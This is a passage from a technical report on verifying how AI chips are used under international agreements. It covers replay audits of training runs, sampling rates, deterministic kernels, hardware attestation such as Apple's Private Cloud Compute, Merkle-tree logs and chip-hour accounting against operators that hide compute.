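Xia and colleagues tested the whole procedure on a model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned for 100 steps with a checkpoint every five. They planted three faults: a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The random challenge selected ten steps. The verifier accepted the first seven and rejected step 35, where the record gave an update size of zero and the replay gave 0.085. Separate checks aimed at the other two faults also detected them.

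Training took 363 seconds, and the audit took 145 even though it stopped at the first fault. It had replayed 34 steps, some more than once, because it checked each chosen step separately. Replaying overlapping stretches only once would shorten the audit.

### How many steps to check

Suppose a run has *N* steps, *k* of them are false, and the verifier checks *s* steps chosen at random. The chance that it picks at least one false step is

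*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*),

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* items from *n*. The fraction is the chance that every check falls on an honest step. With ten checks in a run of 200 steps, the results are as follows:

| False steps out of 200 | Chance that ten checks pick one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 41% |
| 20 | 66% |

The first three figures come from Xia and colleagues, and the last follows from the same formula. To have a 90% chance of picking a single false step, the verifier would need to check 180 of the 200 steps. The real chance of detection can be higher, because a replay that starts at a checkpoint also tests the steps before the chosen one.

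Ten checks are too few for a customer who worries about one poisoned update, but a treaty verifier mostly looks for larger violations. An operator that recorded false steps to free its chips for other work would have to falsify a large share of the run to gain much computing time. In long runs, the number of checks needed to catch this depends on the share of steps falsified and hardly at all on the run's length. If 1% of the engineer's 95,000 steps were false, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

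The compute needed for 300 checks depends on how far apart the saved checkpoints are, because each check replays, on average, about half the steps between two consecutive ones.

| Steps between checkpoints | Storage for the whole run | Steps replayed for 300 checks | Compared with the original run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93 TB | About 150,000 | 158% |
| 100 | 931 TB | About 15,000 | 16% |
| 10 | 9.3 PB | About 1,650 | 1.7% |

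With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, repeating the entire run would take less compute than the checks. An agreement therefore has to set the save interval together with the number of checks. If the parties cared only about violations of 5% or more, 59 checks would give the same 95% chance of catching one, and the verifier could use fewer checkpoints.

### Checking unusual steps first

Xia and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of checks by looking first at steps where the loss or the update size was unusual. They ranked the steps and gave the top 15% about 80% of the checks. The remaining checks went to steps chosen at random from those left.

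They compared this with purely random checks on a model with 1.5 billion weights, trained for 100 steps. For each kind of fault, they calculated how many checks would give at least a 90% chance of picking a false step, then timed audits of that size on an honest run.

| Fault | Random checks | Targeted checks | Median audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate four times too high at 5 steps | 37 | 12 | 265 → 135 seconds (−49%) |
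| Learning rate four times too high at 10 steps | 20 | 6 | 189 → 63 seconds (−67%) |
| 5 skipped updates | 37 | 46 | 265 → 365 seconds (+38%) |

A higher learning rate often makes the update unusually large, which puts the step near the top of the ranking. None of the five skipped updates ranked in the top 15%, so most of the targeted checks went to the wrong steps.

A verifier in the field would do worse than these results suggest. Xia and colleagues set the number of checks knowing where the faults were, which a verifier would not know. The operator also supplies the figures used to rank the steps, and can make a false step look ordinary. In a calculation where the false steps had unremarkable figures, targeted sampling needed 92 checks, compared with 74 for random sampling. The verifier should therefore set the number of random checks as if it had no ranking, and treat any targeted checks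 as extra.

### Why honest runs can give different results

An exact match is a demanding test because AI chips round almost every result. Suppose a calculator keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. When a chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, the total can likewise depend on the order of addition, and the small differences can grow over many training steps.

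The order of addition is usually deterministic. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that inference on NVIDIA chips gave identical results every time if the hardware, software and batch size stayed the same. Changing the batch size could change the order, because the software then chose a different kernel or divided the work differently. The only random differences came from kernels that use atomic additions, in which many parts of the chip add to the same total as soon as each is ready. Such kernels were rare in the serving software Cankaya tested.

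Atomic additions are more common in training, where some kernels use them in the backward pass. Programmers can replace these kernels with ones that add in a fixed order. Xia and colleagues used such kernels to replay 2,100 training steps on models of 7 to 14 billion weights, and every bit matched.

Making training repeatable slowed it down. On the 7-billion-weight model, the complete system increased the time per step by 13% with short texts and 50% with longer ones. Nearly all of the increase came from the fixed-order kernels, while hashing and saving added less than 1%. With these slowdowns, the engineer's 11-day run would take between 12 and 17 days. The slowdown may shrink, since Cankaya reports that DeepSeek already uses repeatable kernels because they make its training more stable and easier to debug.

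To allow an exact replay, the operator has to record the following:

| Record | For a serving request | Also needed for a training step |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Exact chip model | – |
| State of the model | Weights, in the number format used | Optimizer's averages, step count and learning-rate schedule |
| Division of work | How the operator split the model among chips | How the chips combined their gradients |
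| Software | Versions of all libraries, and any custom kernels | Settings that select repeatable kernels |
| Inputs | The request and the batch size at every pass | The exact batches and the position in the data |
| Randomness | Settings for sampling tokens | State of the random-number generator |

Most of these stay the same for days or weeks. A service's batch size changes constantly, but recording it takes only one number per pass.

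### Allowing for small differences

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the other approach in *Trusting What You Cannot See* and accept small numerical differences. Their system, AFTUNE, is for customers who fine-tune a proprietary model through a company's service and never receive the weights. The replay runs on the company's premises, inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area that protects code and data from the machine's owner. The customer learns only whether the check passed.

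These environments often have too little memory for a whole model, so AFTUNE divides the training into blocks. A block might cover four neighbouring layers for eight steps. For each block, the company records the activations entering and leaving during the forward pass, the gradients entering and leaving during the backward pass, and the weights and optimizer state at the start and end. It sends the customer hashes of these records during training. The customer later picks some blocks, and for each one the trusted environment checks the saved data against the hashes, repeats the computation and compares the results. Neighbouring blocks share their boundary data, which links the checks across the whole model.

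Recording increased training time by 11% to 36% on two language models with 8 and 14 billion weights. Recording larger blocks added less overhead, but checking them took longer. For the 14-billion-weight model, checking one block of four layers and eight steps took 78 seconds. Jin and colleagues calculated that checking 5% of the blocks would give a 99% chance of catching a provider that skipped half the training steps, and an 87% chance of catching one that skipped a quarter.

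Tolerances leave some room for cheating, so they have to be tight. In training, the changes needed to plant a hidden behaviour in the weights were far larger than normal rounding differences. In inference at 16-bit precision, the two could overlap, so Jin and colleagues recommend at least 32-bit precision for checking inference. Many services run at lower precision to save money, which makes exact replay more attractive for them.

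AFTUNE's records grow with every token, so they would be very large for a full pretraining run. Dividing a 70-billion-weight model with 80 layers of width 8,192 into blocks of four layers gives 21 boundaries. Saving 16-bit activations and gradients at each boundary for 456 billion tokens would take about 310 petabytes. The operator would have to keep only hashes for most of this data and recompute the data itself when a verifier asks for it. AFTUNE lets the operator rebuild missing checkpoints and activations on the company's own chips, but the rebuilt data must match the hashes exactly. The operator would therefore need exactly repeatable training even if the verifier's check allowed small numerical differences.

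### Replaying a serving request

Exact replay of recorded requests can also support the claim that a cluster only serves models. The operator only needs to save a hash of one set of values from the last layer, rather than every intermediate number, because those values depend on nearly all the computation before them.

Cankaya showed that the verifier doesn't need the same chips as the operator. He wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates how several NVIDIA chips round their results. On a language model with 4 billion weights, its output for the main parts of a layer matched the chips' output bit for bit. The program is slow, but a verifier needs to replay only a small sample. Replaying 3,200 requests would give it a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreported 0.1% of its requests. Cankaya's estimates for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token imply that about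 30 server processors could do this in a day. A verifier who distrusts the chip vendor could therefore check the results on another vendor's processors.

The rounding can also reveal work that the operator didn't declare. Adding other requests to a batch usually changed the rounding of the first request, and their content made no difference. If an operator slipped undeclared requests into a batch, a replay with the declared batch size would often fail to match.

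The test doesn't work when results are the same at every batch size. This happened when the chips processed prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, and some developers, including DeepSeek, use kernels designed to have this property. An agreement could require kernels whose results vary with batch size on clusters where the verifier wants this check, but operators may have good reasons not to use them.

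### Where the replay takes place

ReplayAudit gives the auditor the model's weights, the data and the loss at every step. This is acceptable if the auditor is a customer who supplied the data and will receive the model, but not if the auditor is a foreign inspector.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. Producing these proofs is still far too slow for large models. Jin and colleagues cite a system that took up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had computed a single token correctly.

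Shavit proposed a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside. The cluster would check the operator's transcripts against hashes handed over earlier, replay the chosen steps and test whether the run followed the rules. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the open challenges for verification.

The replay cluster can't be too small. Holding the full training state of a 70-billion-weight model takes at least 13 chips with 80 GB of memory each, not counting activations. With 16 such chips, a step that took 512 chips ten seconds would take more than five minutes, and the 15,000 steps in the table above would take about eight weeks. The 16 chips would also have to add up their results in the same order as the original 512.

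Xia and colleagues' audits also require the same type of chip and the same software as the original training, so a trusted cluster would need a few machines of every type the operator uses, and new ones with each generation. Cankaya's method of imitating the chips might eventually remove the need for matching hardware, but he tested it only on inference.

### What a matching replay leaves open

Replay tests only the work the operator declares, so every declared step could match even if the operator also secretly trained another model.

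The systems described here have also replayed training only at the scale of fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues' complete audits covered 100 steps of low-rank adaptation on a single chip. Jin and colleagues timed their system on 2,048 training samples. Training on hundreds of chips involves many more additions whose order must be repeatable. It also involves hardware faults and restarts, which the transcript would have to account for.

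A harder problem is that a replay can match even if the declared work breaks the rules. Xia and colleagues say their system can't detect harmful data that the operator committed to in advance, because training on it matches the record. The verifier has to examine the data separately, on the trusted cluster.

The operator could also write the code or choose the data to pass a replay while doing something other than what the declaration describes. The computation would really have run and every hash would match, but its stated purpose would be false. Baker and colleagues list tests for such code and data as an open research challenge.

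Until such tests exist, a verifier can make this kind of deception harder. It could accept only training programs built from a shared, published library and a short settings file, which would leave the operator little room to add anything. It could also check on the trusted cluster that the data look like ordinary training data and that the loss falls as expected. Shavit suggests keeping some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. An operator would then have to commit to a transcript without knowing every test it must pass.

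## Attested software and tamper-evident logs

Replaying a declared step can show whether it gives the recorded result, but not what software the machine was running when it wrote the record. Some chips can report which software a machine has loaded and sign the report with a key that the machine's owner cannot copy. A tamper-evident log can store these reports so that nobody can delete or edit one without leaving evidence.

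### Measured boot and remote attestation

A computer starts in stages. A small piece of permanent code loads the firmware, the firmware loads the operating system, and the operating system starts the AI program. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control. It sends the hash, *m*, to a protected chip, which holds a running value *r* and updates it:

*r*(new) = H(*r*(old) followed by *m*).

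Software can add to *r* but can't set it to a chosen value or return it to an earlier one without restarting the machine. The final value therefore depends on every stage and their order. An administrator can install an operating system that misreports everything loaded after it, but the firmware will already have recorded that operating system's hash.

Secure boot, by comparison, refuses to start unapproved software. Measured boot lets anything start but makes it show up in *r*.

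For remote attestation, the verifier sends the machine a fresh random number. The protected chip signs *r* together with that number, and the verifier checks the answer. Bicakci, who proposes attestation for AI systems that assess grant applications (Bicakci, 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*), lists three checks:

- The signature leads back to a certificate from the chip's manufacturer.
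- The measurement matches an approved list.
- The random number is the one the verifier just sent, so the operator can't reuse an old report.

A valid report describes the machine at one moment, so the verifier should request reports at random times, as with Shavit's snapshots. Each signed report should also include a count of restarts. If the count has risen since the last report, the operator might have run other software in between.

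The verifier also needs to know who vouches for the signing key. Anjuna, which sells software for protected cloud machines, documents a version on Microsoft's Azure cloud in which Azure's firmware generates the report used to verify the key. A customer who trusts Microsoft may accept this, but if the operator under inspection had written the firmware, the verifier would be relying on the party it was checking.

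A trusted execution environment applies the same kind of report to part of a machine. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, explains that the aim is to trust only the software inside the protected area and the hardware beneath it, not the boot firmware or the main operating system. This suits a hospital that wants to hide patient records from its cloud provider. A treaty verifier needs a report on everything the machine runs, because the operator could serve a declared model inside the protected area and train another one on the rest of the machine.

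### How Private Cloud Compute works

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a deployed system that comes close to this. iPhones handle simple AI requests themselves and send harder ones to Apple's servers. Apple designed those servers so that even its own administrators can't read the requests. The user's phone acts as the verifier, and it won't send a request until the server has proved what it runs:

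1. Before a server enters service, Apple takes high-resolution images of its components, seals it and activates a tamper switch. Several teams check it again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Apple then issues a certificate for keys held in the server's Secure Enclave, a protected part of the chip.
2. When the server starts, the Secure Enclave loads a list of all the code that may run there. Apple has signed the list and approved it for that particular server, and nobody can add to it while the server is running.
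3. Apple publishes the measurements of every software release in an append-only log, and the software itself within 90 days.
4. The server attests to its software. The phone compares the result with the log and encrypts the request so that only servers with a matching release can read it.

Apple still writes and signs all the software. But to train models on users' requests on these servers, it would have to publish a release that could do so, and outside researchers might then find the change. If Apple didn't publish the release, phones would not send the servers anything.

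Apple also left out the remote login, debugging tools and general-purpose logging that administrators normally use, and the servers can't compile new code while running. The measurement taken at startup therefore stays accurate until the server restarts. On an ordinary cluster, an engineer could log in just after a successful attestation and start different software.

Two features would need to change for an AI agreement. First, a phone checks only the servers it is about to use. Apple could train models on a thousand other servers with the same chips, and no phone would check them. A treaty verifier would need a list of every machine and the key it holds, and would have to challenge them all.

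Second, the servers delete each request after answering it. That is the point of the system for users, but it leaves no requests to replay. An agreement could require the servers to keep encrypted copies of a small random sample of requests for a few weeks, though users would lose the assurance that every request is deleted once it is answered.

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an assessment by a security company, makes the more basic objection that attestation gives users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple has published the source code of the component that builds and checks attestations, along with tools for outside researchers, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. Apple (2026) also published a report by Ernst & Young, for the year to April 2026, that examines Apple's controls over how it sets up the servers. These steps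 make mistakes and careless breaches easier to find, but they don't help a verifier who suspects that Apple itself would sign a false report.

### What the approved list has to cover

Apple's servers run a narrow system made for inference, but most AI clusters use general-purpose frameworks such as PyTorch, which can both train and serve models. If the approved list contains only the framework, the engineer's training job and her colleague's service both pass.

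| What the measurement covers | What a match establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and operating system | The machine started with approved system software | Nearly everything about the workload |
| Container | An approved AI framework is present | Whether it trains or serves |
| Program, with all its scripts | An approved serving program started | Its settings and the model it loaded |
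| Settings and weights | The program loaded the declared model with the declared settings | Whether anything changed later |
| A ban on new code and unrecorded weights | The same work continued until the next restart | Flaws in the approved software |

The list must therefore cover the program and its configuration. Bicakci's design measures the inference program, the weights, the prompt template and the security settings together, so changing any of them changes the measurement.

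The list also has to include hashes of Python scripts. If it covered only compiled programs, it would show the same interpreter for every Python job, as XALT's hashes do.

The last row in the table is the hardest for an AI company to accept. Frameworks often compile kernels after a program starts, which Apple doesn't allow on its servers. The operator of a serving cluster could compile the kernels in advance and then freeze the software for weeks at a time, but researchers who try new training code every day couldn't work that way. So attestation is much better suited to supporting the claim that a cluster only serves models than to monitoring a research cluster. On a research cluster, it can still show which version of the code ran, but a reviewer would have to work out what that version does.

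Somebody also has to maintain the list. Bicakci prefers an independent custodian, because an agency that keeps the list used to check its own system has a conflict of interest. In an agreement between two states, both could sign each addition. They would need a fast procedure for urgent security fixes, since an operator can't leave a known flaw open while waiting for both signatures. Reproducible builds would let reviewers confirm that each hash on the list comes from the source code they read.

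Baker and colleagues suggest that, on chips with secure boot, revoking the vendor's key could transfer the power to approve system software from the vendor to a chosen verifier. The verifier could then veto updates to the operator's machines. An operator might reasonably fear that a rival would use this veto to delay an important update.

### NVIDIA's chips and training clusters

NVIDIA's confidential computing is the closest commercial basis for attested training, because it puts a trusted execution environment on the AI chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains that each H100 has secret keys fused into it at the factory. The chip starts only with signed firmware and produces an attestation report, which is checked by a trusted environment on the machine's main processor. The AI chip's firmware is the same for training and serving, so the main processor has to attest to which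 program is running.

CENSUS, a security company, tested such chips in cloud machines and found that the main attestation steps worked as expected. But it couldn't independently verify the firmware that attestation depends on, and it found that the signing process concentrates trust in the vendors.

Scale has been another obstacle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeats an earlier finding that these protections did not yet cover jobs on several chips at once, and that NVIDIA planned to add multi-chip support in a later generation. The engineer's job ran on 64 machines that exchanged gradients at every step. Even if the protections now work across eight chips in a single machine, they would also have to cover all the traffic between machines without slowing it much.

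A treaty verifier may not need confidential computing, which encrypts memory to keep data from the machine's owner. In an inspection, the owner is the operator, who is entitled to see its own model. The verifier needs a reliable report of the software on each machine. Baker and colleagues therefore treat secure boot as a requirement for on-chip verification, and confidential computing as helpful but optional. Confidential computing becomes important when the verifier wants to run its own tests on the operator's model without either side seeing the other's secrets.

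Apple has since adopted NVIDIA's technology for a large service. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (2026) announces that some requests will run in Google's data centres on NVIDIA chips, with Intel processors and a Google security chip. In addition to using the protected area, Apple requires all software, from the firmware to the application, to be open to inspection, which is the wider coverage a treaty verifier would want. It also keeps an append-only record of all the hardware in the service. Attestation must rest on at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data if tampered with. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview.

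This is still inference, with software that one company controls. But it shows that a large operator will accept strict attestation on rented AI chips when it has a commercial reason to.

### Detecting deletion with a Merkle tree

An attestation report is useful later only if nobody can quietly lose it. A daily hash of the whole log would reveal a change, but to check a single record the verifier would need the whole log. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this. Suppose the log has four job records, A to D:

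| Level | Contents |
|---|---|
| Records | A, B, C, D |
| Hash of each record | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* |
| Hash of each pair | *p* = H(*a*, *b*) and *q* = H(*c*, *d*) |
| Root | *R*₄ = H(*p*, *q*) |

The operator gives the verifier only the root. If the verifier later asks about record C, the operator hands over C with the two hashes *d* and *p*. The verifier computes *c* from the record, then *q*, then the root, and checks that the result matches *R*₄. The verifier learns nothing about A, B or D if the operator hashed each record with its own random string.

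The number of hashes needed to prove that a record is in the log grows slowly as the log gets longer. For a log the size of Meta's, with about 4 million jobs, the operator would need 22 hashes, or about 700 bytes.

Now suppose the operator adds records E and F. It hashes them and combines the results as *s* = H(*e*, *f*), and the new root is

*R*₆ = H(*R*₄, *s*).

The operator sends the verifier *R*₆ and *s*. The verifier already has *R*₄, so it can compute the new root. A match with *R*₆ proves that the first four records are still there, unchanged and in the same order.

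If the operator had deleted C in the meantime, D and E would each have moved up a place, and the first four records would be A, B, D and E. Their root isn't *R*₄, and no value of *s* would make the calculation give the right result. Rewriting B would also fail, because it would change *b*, then *p*, then the root. The tree can't restore deleted records, so an agreement has to treat a record that the operator can't produce as a violation in itself.

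An operator might keep two logs and show a different one to each inspector. Inspectors can catch this by comparing the root hashes they have received. Apple's rules for a related kind of log, which lists the certificates that identify websites, forbid operators from presenting conflicting views of the log at different times or to different parties.

Like any other commitment, the tree preserves false entries just as it does true ones. Sending a new root every minute would take 46 kilobytes a day and leave an operator almost no time to change an entry, but it wouldn't stop the operator from logging a lie planned in advance.

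The remedy is to have an attested program write the log instead of the administrator. If the program reads the hashes of the container, scripts and settings directly and records them, a false job name hardly matters. The protected chip could also number each record as it signs it, which would expose any records the operator withholds. A verifier who received records 1,041 and 1,043, for example, would see that 1,042 was missing.

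### Signed records of training jobs

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a training platform that writes such records automatically. The name refers to an AI bill of materials, a list of everything that went into a model. A user submits a model, a dataset and settings. The platform runs the training in a container, then hashes the inputs, settings, software environment, logs and finished model, and signs the list. Anyone with the platform's public key can later check whether a file has changed.

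The records cost very little time. The researchers trained small models on one consumer graphics card:

| Length of training | Time to create the record | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| 13.1 seconds | 0.39 seconds | 3.0% |
| 58.5 seconds | 0.39 seconds | 0.7% |
| 230.8 seconds | 0.38 seconds | 0.2% |

Creating a record took about the same time however long the job ran, because the platform does most of its processing after training ends. But larger files take longer to hash. At an assumed rate of one gigabyte per second, hashing a 980 GB checkpoint from the 70-billion-weight model would take 16 minutes on one machine, or 15 seconds if all 64 machines hashed their own shares. Hashing 95 checkpoints this second way would take a total of 24 minutes over an 11-day run.

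The platform's main drawback is that users can't run their own code. It uses no special hardware, so its records would be unreliable if they could. Vandendriessche and colleagues therefore offer only a fixed set of TensorFlow programs for classification and regression, which can't be used to train a large language model. They acknowledge that a user who broke out of the container or obtained the signing key could defeat the scheme, and that the platform wouldn't detect harmful data in a valid format.

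Vandendriessche and colleagues also assume that the platform is a neutral third party, perhaps backed by a consumer protection agency. An AI company that ran the platform on its own cluster would be signing its own declarations. They suggest adding trusted execution environments later, which would move some of the trust from the platform's owner to the hardware.

Baker and colleagues propose to start from the hardware. In their scheme, the operator's chips would sign workload certificates that state how they produced each result. Certificates for the engineer's job and her colleague's service might contain the following:

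| Field | Training | Serving |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Hash of the previous checkpoint | Hash of the model's weights |
| Software | Hashes of code and settings | Hashes of code and settings |
| Input | Hash of the training data used | Hash of the requests |
| Result | Hash of the new checkpoint | Hash of the answers |
| Chips and time | Identity of each chip, start and end | Identity of each chip, start and end |

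Each training certificate starts from the final checkpoint of the previous certificate. A verifier could therefore trace the certificates from a deployed model back to its random initial weights to get the declared training history that Baker and colleagues want for any widely used model.

The certificates could also show that the record is complete. If secure boot is permanent, the chip never runs without the software that writes certificates, so the operator can't skip or delete one. The certified hours for each chip should then account for all the time it was switched on. Baker and colleagues therefore think certificates could cover three of their four subgoals, all except the one concerning undeclared clusters.

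AICert, from Mithril Security, is an existing but limited form of software attestation that uses boot measurements to tie a model's weights to the settings and data used to produce them. Vandendriessche and colleagues write that it works only for fine-tuning inside one predefined container and gives only a coarse view of what happens during the run. In a full version, the software that writes certificates would also have to find the weights and data in the chip's memory even if the operator had disguised them. Baker and colleagues still consider this problem unsolved.

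Certificates that contained only salted hashes would expose little, though their number and timing would still show how fast a developer was training, much as a job log does. They would also be easy to compare with physical readings. For example, a chip whose certificates record only serving should never show the electrical pattern of an optimizer step.

### Whose chips to trust

Every method based on attestation depends on the company that made the signing chip. Attestation products are already in daily use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates attestation as near-term where it builds on existing commercial environments, but expects it to need years of research before it can withstand a hostile state. *Beyond Training* finds commercial technology in production for 15 of 20 ways to govern inference, but rates none of them adequate against a state that runs the service itself and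 might, for example, subvert attestation or lie about which model is deployed.

Researchers have demonstrated attacks on trusted execution environments using physical access to the machine, and chip makers have generally replied that their products aren't designed to prevent such attacks. An operator has physical access to its own machines, so the verifier would need seals, cameras and random inspections in addition to the trusted hardware.

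Even supporters of the technology have doubts about it. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a blog whose author praises Apple's system, describes a list of vulnerabilities that grows every year and attestation infrastructure that doesn't work at scale. Baker and colleagues think the current and next generations of AI chips are unlikely to be secure enough, and hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. However, they regard chip-based methods as the most informative and think these methods might become reliable in the longer run.

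Cankaya goes further in a working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, arguing that rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own. He advises researchers to stop pursuing complex chips that both sides could trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could hide a malicious change in a chip without adding a component or altering the chip's visible layout. Specialists have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear agreement could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

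His argument is strongest where the chip vendor and the data centre's operator answer to the same government. American inspectors might well believe a report signed by an NVIDIA chip in a Chinese data centre, if they were sure the chip was genuine. Chinese inspectors would have much less reason to believe the same report from an American data centre, since Washington could press NVIDIA to sign something false. American inspectors would have the same problem with Huawei chips in Chinese data centres.

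Apple's rule of two independent vendors suggests a partial answer. Each machine could carry a security chip from each side, and a report would count only if both chips signed it. But Apple's partners, NVIDIA, Intel and Google, are all American. A second security chip could also confirm only what it can observe directly, such as the firmware that the machine loads. It would have to rely on the AI chip's own reports for anything that happens inside that chip.

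Cankaya proposes instead that each side check the evidence on its own computer. The operator's data would go to both computers in a sealed room at the operator's site. The computers would repeat the declared work separately and release a result only if their results matched. Both sides would have to trust only simple optical parts, such as a fibre splitter that copies a signal, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips, and the operator would see everything that leaves the room.

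Nobody has yet built the whole system, and Cankaya invites readers to look for flaws in it. He expects that it could work with existing AI chips, and wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors. His design doesn't depend on the operator's logs, because separate devices hash the cluster's network traffic. The operator can still supply a list of what each stretch of traffic contained, which the two computers then check. An attested log could provide that list, and if someone had forged the log's signatures, the replay might still reveal that the list was false.

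## Work outside the scheduler: accounting for every chip-hour

Even a tamper-evident log contains only the work that the logging software handled. To check whether it is complete, the verifier has to compare it with a total from another source, such as the number of chips in the building multiplied by the hours in the month.

Even on an honest cluster, some chip-hours never appear as jobs in the main scheduler's log.

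| Reason | What the main log shows | What could explain the hours |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer logs in to a machine directly to fix a program | An idle machine | Login records and the engineer's files |
| Technicians test machines after a repair or update | Machines out of service | Repair tickets and test results |
| Another team manages a separate partition, or group of machines | Nothing, if the team keeps its own records | The team's records |
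| A second scheduler, such as Kubernetes beside Slurm, runs services | Nothing, or one very long job | The second scheduler's log |
| A machine fails and waits for a part | A machine out of service | Error messages and the order for the part |

None of these is suspicious in itself. The launcher's logs on Blue Waters missed about 1% of node-hours even though nobody was cheating. But an operator could cite any of them to conceal training, so the verifier should ask for the evidence in the last column.

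### The chip-hour ledger

Compute accounting, Scher and Thiergart's remedy for incomplete logs, turns this comparison into a ledger. In its simplest form, the verifier calculates

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − verified work − justified idle time.

Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips, and the verifier examines a 30-day month.

| Entry | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 7,200,000 | 100% |
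| Declared work that passed replay or another check | 6,048,000 | 84% |
| Idle and repair time with evidence | 504,000 | 7% |
| Unexplained | 648,000 | 9% |

The unexplained 9% is equivalent to 900 chips working all month. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the rate assumed earlier for an H100, those chips could perform

648,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 9.3 × 10²³ operations.

Twelve such months would allow 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so an operator that explained 91% of its chip-hours could still have trained a model above that threshold within a year.

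To rule this out, the unexplained share would have to stay below about 8%, or below 0.8% on a cluster with 100,000 chips. An agreement should therefore set the limit in chip-hours or operations instead of as a percentage, and add up the unexplained remainders from all of an operator's clusters. Baker and colleagues also suggest a safety margin against violations split between declared and hidden clusters. For example, the limit for each could be half the size of the violation the agreement aims to prevent.

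The ledger has to record when each gap occurred and on which chips, because two clusters with the same monthly remainder can present very different risks. A few idle minutes between jobs on scattered machines are of little use for training a large model, but 900 neighbouring chips that are free all month are very useful.

Even the verified work is somewhat uncertain, because the verifier checks only a sample. After 300 clean checks, about 1% of the verified work could still be false, which in this ledger is another 60,000 chip-hours. The verifier should make each job's chance of being checked proportional to its chip-hours, since giving every job an equal chance would mostly select small ones.

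### What a job should have cost

Replaying a job can confirm its result without showing how many chip-hours it originally took. An operator could declare genuine work, overstate the chip-hours it used, and spend the excess on something else.

One of Baker and colleagues' methods calculates the time a job should have needed:

allowed chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation).

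Utilisation here counts only useful operations, not those the program repeats to save memory. The verifier assumes a high figure so that an operator can't gain hidden capacity by running its jobs more efficiently than expected.

The engineer's training run took 1.9 × 10²³ operations and about 135,000 chip-hours. An H100 peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so her utilisation was about 40%. Baker and colleagues note that large training runs commonly reach around 50%. If the verifier assumes 50%, it will allow her 108,000 chip-hours and treat the other 27,000 as unexplained, although she did nothing wrong. If it assumes 40% and she had achieved 50%, she could use 27,000 chip-hours for hidden work.

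The verifier can narrow this range with data from similar clusters and by timing parts of the job on the same type of chip. Baker and colleagues also suggest giving technical help to operators that fall short of the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation. A single figure won't work for every job, because utilisation can vary from below 1% to around 90%.

If the operator in the example overstated the chip-hours used by all its verified work by 10%, it would hide about 550,000 chip-hours a month. Together with the 648,000 unexplained chip-hours, that makes 1.2 million a month, or 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations a year. Nearly half of this hidden capacity would be in chip-hours that the verifier thought it had accounted for.

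Baker and colleagues identify three ways to inflate a job's apparent cost, each with a possible remedy:

- The operator might declare the same work more than once. The verifier can search for duplicates and near-duplicates, and require the operator to reuse stored results where that is reasonable.
- The operator might declare code with calculations that contribute nothing to the result. The verifier can analyse the code and check whether the model performs as well as its declared size and training would predict.
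- The operator might declare answers from an expensive model when it could predict them more cheaply. The verifier can require the replay to match intermediate values inside the model as well as the answers.

They consider padded code the hardest of these to rule out. Their other two methods of compute accounting use physical measurements, which can make the verifier less dependent on assumptions about efficiency.

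### Idle chips and work unrelated to AI

Idle time needs evidence too, because an operator could list a working chip as idle. The simplest proof is to switch the chip off under seal. If it must stay on, the verifier could fill its memory.

Cankaya describes a test in which the verifier loads random data into all of a machine's memory and storage, then asks for pieces of it at unpredictable times and measures how quickly the machine returns them. Random data can't be compressed, so a machine that holds all of it has no room for a model. Ordinary working memory returns data in about 100 nanoseconds, while even a very fast solid-state disk takes several thousand. A slow response may therefore mean that the operator has moved the data elsewhere to free some memory.

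Filling the working memory of a group of machines would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours. This is too disruptive for a busy service but reasonable for machines that the operator says it won't need for a week. Early experiments have begun, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration of a network probe that can tell whether an answer came from the right machine or its neighbour. The verifier might therefore have to disconnect the machines from each other first.

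The ledger also has to cover other uses of AI chips, such as climate simulation. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could move this work to ordinary processors, which the ledger doesn't cover. Otherwise, the verifier could replay a simulation between two saved states, much as it replays training between checkpoints. If a program examines many separate items, such as possible drugs, the verifier could repeat the analysis for a random sample. If the work isn't sensitive, the operator could show the verifier what it ran.

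### Recording everything that enters and leaves

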